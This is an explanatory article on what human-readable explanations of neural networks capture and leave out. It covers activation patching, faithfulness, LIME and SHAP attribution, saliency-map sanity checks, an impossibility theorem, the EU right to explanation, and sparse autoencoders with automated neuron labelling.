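# What human-readable explanations of neural networks capture and what they leave out

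## What counts as an explanation of a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label, a score or a probability for each possible next word. It computes the output in layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. For a whole layer, this is h = f(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W and b hold the weights and constants, and f is the fixed function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusts each parameter a little to reduce the error. The parameters stay fixed after training. The values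 in h are the layer's activations, which change with every input.

Anyone with a network's file can read all of its weights, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that this hardly helps. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but training leaves it with millions of weights, and nobody they knew could explain how the network used those weights to distinguish cats from dogs. They attribute the difficulty to the length of the description such a network needs. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, even though 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has such a short list for Go, where any handful of rules omits much that would improve play. Image networks are similar to Go. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet,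 a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the smaller networks were unintelligible to a reader.

A printout of a neural network's parameters is accurate and complete, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. An explanation has to be much smaller than the network it explains, so it usually has to omit something.

### Interventions

Watching a network's activations shows which ones vary with the output. Researchers find out which ones the output depends on by changing them. In an ablation, they remove a part of the network, usually by overwriting its activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs, and check whether the network still produces the behaviour.

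An activation usually carries several kinds of information at once, and an ablation removes all of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a more selective technique, patching, with the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence and overwrites the activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about the landmark. Language and grammar can't explain the change because they are the same in both sentences. Repeating the swap at each layer shows where the model carries information about the landmark. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence in place of the Louvre sentence would instead show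 where the model keeps track of language.

Copying activations between runs tests different things depending on the direction. Suppose a clean run gives the right answer and a corrupted run does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between word positions, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or the encoding of either word breaks the completion. When each is restored on its own in a corrupted run, only the neuron brings the completion back, because the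 copied "Nobel" has no effect without "Peace". A researcher who ran only the restoring test would therefore miss the head and both word encodings.

Ablation can also understate what a head contributes, because in some language models a backup head takes over when researchers ablate the head that normally does a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation revealed only about 30% of the original head's contribution. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing how the input was corrupted or how the output was measured could lead to disparate conclusions about the same model. Patching is still a standard tool. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies it to models reading computer code, repeats the field's usual caution that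 a patching result is evidence of a causal contribution under one set-up, not an account of the model's whole algorithm, and that it covers only the kinds of prompt the researchers chose.

### What people explain, and how

Explanations of a neural network can be about different things. Suppose a bank trains a network on past loans to output "approve" or "refuse" for each application. A refused applicant wants an explanation of one output. A regulator may want an explanation of a general behaviour, such as how the network treats people with short credit histories. An engineer who notices a neuron with high activations on certain applications wants an explanation of an internal part, and a manager who wonders whether a published formula could replace the network needs an explanation of the whole model. The bank's analysts might also retrain the network without postcodes and write up what happened,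 which would be an explanation of an experiment. An explanation that is good for one of these purposes can be worthless for another. For example, a good description of the engineer's neuron may not help the applicant, because that neuron may have played no part in the refusal.

The accounts also differ in how they are produced. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to the finished model, such as one that scores how much each field of the application form mattered to the output. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this approach with models designed to supply the explanation, such as decision trees, and argues that for neural networks neither approach has reliably produced explanations that are true to the model. A language model can also produce its own account in the text it writes before or after an answer. A report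 is a document in which a person or an AI agent describes an experiment and its results.

A mechanistic explanation describes how a network's internal parts cause its output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define it strictly, with four conditions. The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it refers to really exist and aren't just convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, following the process from input to output without unexplained gaps. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong. A language model's written reasoning falls outside this definition because reading it helps explain the larger system that generates text word by word, rather than the network itself.

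Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic research rests on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A network may use concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these with effort and a good teacher, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might resist any translation into human terms. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, mechanistic research will fail, and better tools will not fix that. The strong form of the principle holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within "some explanatory complexity class"; the weak form claims this for most of it. The paper does not define that class or argue that either form is true, so for now the principle is closer to a working hope than to a testable claim. Even if it is false, a network full of alien concepts could still contain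 a few parts that people can understand.

### Faithful, plausible, complete, short

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually does, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. For example, a bank that uses a network to decide on loans could train a second program on reasons that loan officers have written in the past, and have it attach a fluent reason to every refusal. The officers would probably find these reasons convincing, but nothing would ensure that they matched the network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's own example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's reasoning. They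 argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would have no connection with the model's reasoning.

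One common substitute is to compare outputs. If the explanation is a rule that gives answers, its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model. If it is not a rule, researchers can ask people to use it to predict the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that comparing outputs tests faithfulness only if we assume that two models which make the same predictions also reason in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject that assumption. For them, an explanation is faithful, in the sense that matters for mechanistic work, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations there, over a stated set of inputs. This standard is much more demanding, and few explanations that an ordinary person could read are designed to meet it.

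Completeness is the share of the behaviour or computation that an explanation accounts for, and it is separate from faithfulness. The statement "The network reads the income field" may be perfectly faithful but cover almost nothing. The printout of parameters covers everything but is too long for a reader to understand.

People do not normally expect an explanation to be complete. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another, and found that they select one or two causes from a great many, with some bias. They also explain by contrast. The question is nearly always "Why P rather than Q?", even when the person asking doesn't mention Q. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the question is why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but a bad one if the question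 is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Miller also imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six, without mentioning wings, eyes or stingers. In Miller's view, giving a lay reader the full chain of causes would not by itself count as an explanation.

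A selective answer of this kind can be both short and faithful, as long as it addresses the contrast the reader has in mind. Selection also gives the explainer discretion. Miller notes that someone who mainly wants to win trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. This conclusion seems too strong for very simple cases, since if a network played tic-tac-toe by following three rules exactly, stating those rules would lose nothing. It is probably right for networks of practical interest. They propose grading faithfulness by degree, and separately for different regions of the input, so that users can rely on an explanation where it holds and ignore it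 elsewhere.

### A rule that is right 95% of the time

The bank's network shows why the regions matter. Suppose an analyst explains it with a single rule, that the network approves anyone who earns more than 30,000 a year. The rule matches the network's decisions on 950 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. The network refuses the other 50, all of whom are self-employed and earn more than 30,000.

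Suppose further that 80 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed. The rule is then right for all 920 of the others but for only 30 (37.5%) of the self-employed. A reviewer who checked 20 applicants at random would have a better than one in three chance of finding no errors. The rule would mislead a refused self-employed applicant with an income of 40,000, because it predicts that she would get the loan. It also leaves out what she needs to know, which is what would have changed the outcome.

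*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures this problem as the largest difference between any group's fidelity and the average, which here is 57.5 percentage points. Gaps in real data can be much smaller. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted simple stand-in models to several classifiers. In one test on a standard income dataset, with a decision tree as the stand-in, fidelity differed between groups by 4.5 points on average. The groups with the worst fidelity were still generally minorities, and the gaps were often larger when the explanation was shortened by using fewer features in the stand-in.

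A cruder version of this problem arose in Austria, where a mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in its judgment that the firm told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to her being treated as not creditworthy. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so its explanation must be faithful. Handing over the algorithm alone is not concise and intelligible enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense.

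The bank's one-line rule is short and easy to understand, but the self-employed applicant would still get a false answer from it. If the network approves self-employed people only when they also have three years of accounts, adding that condition as a second line would correct all 50 misses and show her what to change. It would also double the length of the explanation, and a network trained on real loans probably has many more exceptions.

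## What do input scores and simplified stand-in models leave out?

The bank's analyst used one rule for every applicant, and it failed for the self-employed. A single decision is easier to explain because the explanation only has to hold for inputs close to the one being explained. Most popular post-hoc methods work this way. They score each part of the input, such as a field on the loan form, a word or a pixel, by how much it counted towards the output. Researchers call this feature attribution, where "feature" means a part of the input, not a direction in the network's activations.

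### A simple model fitted around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs to run a model but doesn't need access to its weights. Suppose a program sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and someone wants to know why it labelled one post "atheism". LIME makes many copies of the post, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a formula that predicts the classifier's output by adding up one number for each word still present. Copies that more closely resemble the original post count more in the fit. The formula is limited to a few words, and their numbers are the explanation.

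In symbols, LIME searches a family of simple models for the stand-in g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the original model, x is the input to explain, z is one of the altered copies, and z′ is that copy written as a list with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word deleted. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the version for text, it is zero for formulas of up to K words and infinite for longer ones, which limits formulas to K words.

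Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. LIME's word scores helped reveal that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

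LIME cannot explain some kinds of behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of image patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the model's output bends sharply even close to x, no weighted sum will match it well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the remaining error can be measured and shown to the user as a warning. Users must also choose K, σ and the distance D, and different choices can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the noise from random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in the fitting that LIME users should not overlook.

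### Sharing an output among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticised LIME's weights as heuristic and proposed scores based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In their method, SHAP, the players are the fields of the form and the payoff is the model's output. The calculation starts from the network's average output, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then reveals her fields one at a time and credits each field with the change in the expected output. The credit depends on the order in which the fields appear, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

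φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

F is the set of all fields, φᵢ is the score of field i, and the sum runs over every set S of fields that leaves out i. f(S) is the expected output when only the fields in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the fields in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores and the average output add up to the model's actual output. Second, an absent input scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, its score does not fall. LIME would also produce Shapley values if it used one particular set of weights. But none of the three properties guarantees that a reader can tell from a SHAP score what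 would happen if the input changed.

An exact calculation needs the expected output for every set of fields, and a form with 20 fields has more than a million such sets, so programs estimate the scores from a sample of them. Programs also need values for the fields not yet revealed, and commonly draw these from the training data as if the fields were independent of one another. This shortcut can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of accounts, and the network's output for them affects the real applicant's scores.

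### Heat maps, and a test with scrambled weights

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, a picture in which the colour of each pixel shows its importance score. The simplest heat map uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the model's score S for a label such as "bird" changes when a pixel x changes slightly. The gradient can miss important pixels. If a photograph contains two clear signs of a bird and either one would be enough, changing one of them hardly affects S, so the pixels in both get importance scores near zero.

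Researchers have devised several remedies. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x̄, typically a black image, and fades the photograph in. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the difference between the photograph and the baseline:

(x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation produces crisp pictures by discarding negative values at each layer as it calculates the gradient. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that still has a spatial layout and produces a coarse heatmap.

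Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, from output to input. After each step they redrew the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. After the last step, nothing the network had learned remained, so a map that reflected its learning should have changed completely.

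The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once, but the outline of the bird was still visible after several steps, and a person could easily have taken the map for a real explanation. The outline persists because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

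In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, even though the network had not learned to recognise new digits. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Viewers expect an object's outline to matter, so they find such a map plausible whether or not it accurately reflects how the network works.

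Guided backpropagation may fail the scrambling test only on some images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result depends on the data. Its experiments used images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known in advance which object an explanation should highlight. On these images, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed.

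The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier called HiT, finds that scrambling changes the maps a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Passing the test doesn't justify that conclusion, because a program that drew a different random pattern for every set of weights would also pass.

### Three functions with the same scores

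An explanation method can depend on every detail of a model and still leave the reader unable to predict what the model will do. For example, a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might be one of three functions. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the third function outputs the average of the inputs. We want to explain the model's output at (1, 1), using (0, 0) as the baseline. All three functions output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0).

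With two inputs there are two orders, so the Shapley formula weights each by one half. Under AND, the first input adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it scores 0.5. Under OR, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it again scores 0.5. Under the average, it adds 0.5 in either order. The second input gets the same scores by symmetry. Integrated Gradients also gives both inputs 0.5 in every case if the functions are extended to in-between values in the usual way, as xy for AND, x + y − xy for OR and (x + y)/2 for the average.

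| Function | Shapley scores | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient | Output when the first input becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a bank's model computes an approval score from two inputs, a good income and a steady job. If a successful applicant learns that each input counted for 0.5, she still cannot tell whether losing her job would remove all of her score, half of it or none.

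A LIME-style fit with a constant term and equal weights on all four possible inputs also gives 0.5 and 0.5 for each function. Reporting the fit's error would help a little, since the fit is exact for the average but off by 0.25 at every point for AND and OR. The plain gradient does best here. It equals the drop in output when the first input becomes 0, because each of these functions changes at a constant rate as one input moves from 1 to 0, which is rarely true of a neural network.

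### When the methods disagree

The gradient and the Shapley scores differ for AND even though both are calculated correctly, because they measure different things. Practitioners often see such differences. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 almost always used more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the raw numbers would differ, but they were concerned when methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

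Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures of agreement between two explanations. The most lenient is the share of inputs that appear in both top-k lists, and the strictest counts an input only if it also has the same rank and sign in both. They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite order for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

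For images, agreement between the methods depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which both scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen practitioners and researchers. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They favoured SHAP, but this is weak evidence that SHAP is more faithful, since they had no independent way to check.

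*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that different explanation methods agree about it, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. This might spare practitioners from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about AND, OR and the average, yet a reader can't use either method to tell these three functions apart.

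### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the problem with the three functions is general. The theorem covers every method with two properties. The first, which the paper calls "completeness", is that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to how much of the model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. The second is linearity, which means that when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

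The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two claims about how the output responds to one input near the case in question. For example, one claim might be that a higher income raises the approval score and the other that it lowers it. The user sees only the scores. Let the specificity be the guaranteed chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and the sensitivity the guaranteed chance of accepting the second when that is true. Then

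specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

A model with income as its only input shows why. The adding-up property requires the score for income to equal the output at the applicant's income minus the output at the baseline, say an income of zero. Suppose the output is 0.5 at her income of 40,000 and rises with income in that region. Her income scores 0.4 if the output at zero is 0.1, 0 if it is 0.5, and −0.4 if it is 0.9. A small pay rise would help her equally in all three cases. The score differs because the model treats people with no income differently, which is irrelevant to her question. The proof extends this result to many inputs and shows that any behaviour near the applicant can occur with any score.

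The proof needs two assumptions:

1. The input varies continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The AND and OR example has inputs of only 0 and 1, so it illustrates the theorem without being an instance of it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete inputs with more than a few values.
2. The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple bends elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and for them most methods give correct answers.

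These guarantees must hold for every model in the family, including models that training would rarely produce, so SHAP could still work well on typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They trained ten networks on each and checked whether the scores showed if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

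On images, every method was close to guessing, but the experiments tested single pixels, and people who look at a heat map usually care about whole regions. The results for tables are more worrying, because scores for named inputs can influence real decisions. A Shapley value of zero does not, in general, show that an input has no effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

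### Asking a narrower question

Because of their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the task before choosing a method. To check whether a very small change to one input would affect the output, users can rely on the plain gradient. To find out what would happen to the applicant's loan with three years of accounts instead of two, the bank can change that field and run the network again.

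Running the model repeatedly can also answer harder questions, but it may take many more runs. To find out whether an input affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues sample changed values of it and check whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen threshold. This test never reports an effect that isn't there, and the chance of missing a real one shrinks with each run. Their formula assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, which in their example is one unit for each unit of input. The test in that example looks for a 1% change in output when inputs vary by up to 5%. For one input, five runs detect a real effect more than 90% of the time. For ten inputs that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the same detection rate takes about 20,000 runs. Because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, this approach is better for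 testing a specific suspicion than for an open-ended search. It also gives only a yes or no answer, which is less than most people mean by an explanation.

Another reply is to avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the best-known advocate of this view, argues that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot be unfaithful. Critics usually object that complex models are often more accurate. Rudin disputes that this is generally true, especially for data in tables with meaningful columns.

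Her argument is strong in the bank's case. If a list of ten rules approves nearly the same people as the network, the bank gains little from using the network, and its applicants lose a clear explanation of the decision. Her argument is much weaker for photographs or ordinary text, where nobody has a short list of rules that performs as well. A model with a simple form can also be too large to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues note that readers cannot be expected to follow a linear model in which hundreds of inputs matter, even if they can inspect every weight.

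### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Scientists also use these methods to try to learn how nature works. They train a network to predict something in nature, then find out which inputs it relies on. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network that predicts perfectly need not reveal how nature works. Researchers check the network's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither comparison tests whether the network reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

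For example, a network might predict storms from barometer readings. A faithful explanation would show that the network relies on the barometer, but a reader might wrongly conclude that barometers cause storms. A better explanation of the network would not reveal that mistake, but changing a barometer's reading and watching the weather would.

Oh and Jin distinguish between using such explanations to claim that an input is part of the mechanism and using them to claim only that it might be. They hold that reliability and faithfulness alone cannot support the stronger claim. Even the weaker one needs outside support, such as an established theory, similar findings in systems that scientists already understand, or a way to test the idea by experiment. Their argument applies equally to mechanistic explanations, which still describe the network, only in more detail.

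One objection is that a model that tracks the world reliably already gives us good reason to believe its outputs. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions and reject it only for claims about mechanism. Their argument seems right, and it resembles the warning that correlation is not causation, but it is less clear how many scientists need to hear it. Oh and Jin list many fields that use these methods but do not count how often researchers overclaim, and they grant that a scientist would not publish a claim about mechanism based on a faithful attribution alone. The earlier results on SHAP and heat maps are more pressing in practice because they cast doubt on whether the explanation is faithful.

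The gap matters less to a refused loan applicant, because she wants to know why the network refused her, and the network made the decision. Oh and Jin's point would matter if the bank then claimed that self-employment causes people to default.

### An explanation required by law

European Union law gives people in her position a right to an explanation, and the case of the Austrian phone contract shows what it must contain. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula behind her score, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check this information.

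In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice took a different approach and reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. They cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court held that neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step gives them that understanding. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its system is too complicated. If it objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

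The explanation must let the customer understand which of her personal data the company used and how. The Court suggests telling her how different data would have affected the result. It does not discuss SHAP or any similar method, but a list of Shapley scores would be a doubtful way to do this. The bank or credit agency could do it more directly by changing her data, running the system again and telling her the new result.

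## Can one sentence say what a neuron or feature does?

Input scores and repeated runs relate a network's output to its inputs, but don't describe what happens in between. The bank's engineer, who noticed a neuron with high activations on certain loan applications, needs a description of that neuron. The shortest useful description would be a label such as "self-employed applicants". Language models have written labels like this for hundreds of thousands of neurons. A label can be wrong about which inputs activate the neuron. Even a label that is right about the inputs can mislead the engineer if the neuron has little influence on the decision.

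### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons activate strongly on inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a fixed pattern across the layer's neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three topics. It could use the activations (1, 0) for legal text, (0, 1) for football and (0.6, 0.8) for baking. The first neuron is then active on legal text and baking, and the second on football and baking, so neither has a single meaning. Later layers can still tell the topics apart as long as they rarely occur together. A report on a footballer's trial would produce (1, 1), which is close to what a text strongly about baking would produce. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for a great many nearly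 perpendicular directions, so such mix-ups are much milder.

### Rewriting activations as features

If the hypothesis is right, it makes more sense to label the directions than the neurons, but first someone has to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

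z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each value in z is the strength of one feature, each column of W_d is that feature's direction, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of W_d usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

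In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of a typical size on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each SAE rewrote 2,304 activations using a dictionary of 73,728 features, with roughly 80 to 320 features active at a time.

In the two-neuron layer, the activations (0.6, 0.8) can be written as 0.6 of legal text plus 0.8 of football, with a penalty of 1.4λ, or as 1 of baking, with a penalty of λ. Baking is the correct answer and has the lower loss. For the footballer's trial, the correct answer is 1 of legal text plus 1 of football, with a penalty of 2λ. But 1.25 of baking plus 0.25 of legal text also adds up to (1, 1), with a penalty of only 1.5λ. The wrong answer has the lower loss here, so a low loss does not guarantee that an SAE has found the features the network uses.

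### Writing and scoring labels

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automatically labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. A program ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and collected the 20 with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 read these examples and wrote a short label. Given only the label and some further text, GPT-4 then predicted how active the neuron would be on each word. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

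A more demanding test is to replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how much GPT-2's output changes, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average activation. Bills and colleagues tried this, but it took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 reached 0.8. The average for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147, even when the test included texts that strongly activated the neuron. Scores were worse in later layers and in larger models. The low scores were partly due to GPT-4, since people wrote better labels, but the neurons were also hard to label. When Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could label well, the average rose to 0.718. Some increase was expected because they chose the directions for their scores, but one this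 large suggests that neurons are a poor choice of unit.

The correlation score is also biased towards labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't". EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source labelling tools, points out that the label "the word 'stop'" could still get a high correlation. Most words in any text are not "stop", and the label correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on them.

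EleutherAI tried an easier task called detection, in which a language model reads the label and several whole passages, then judges which passages activate the feature. Detection scores have become common for SAE features since *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Korznikov and colleagues, for example, tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not. The score is the share of correct judgements, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

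### A label that fits every strong example

Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 passages through a model and looks at one feature. The 20 passages with the highest activations are all contracts and statutes, so GPT-4 writes "fires on legal text". The full counts are:

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Other text | 700 | 98,800 | 99,500 |
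| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of passages covered by the label that activate the feature, here 300 out of 500, or 60%. Recall is the share of passages activating the feature that the label covers, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The label fits all of the strongest examples but misses 700 passages that activate the feature. If those 700 are recipes, rules of games and safety notices, a better label would be "text about what someone must do", which might also explain why the feature is inactive on 200 legal passages.

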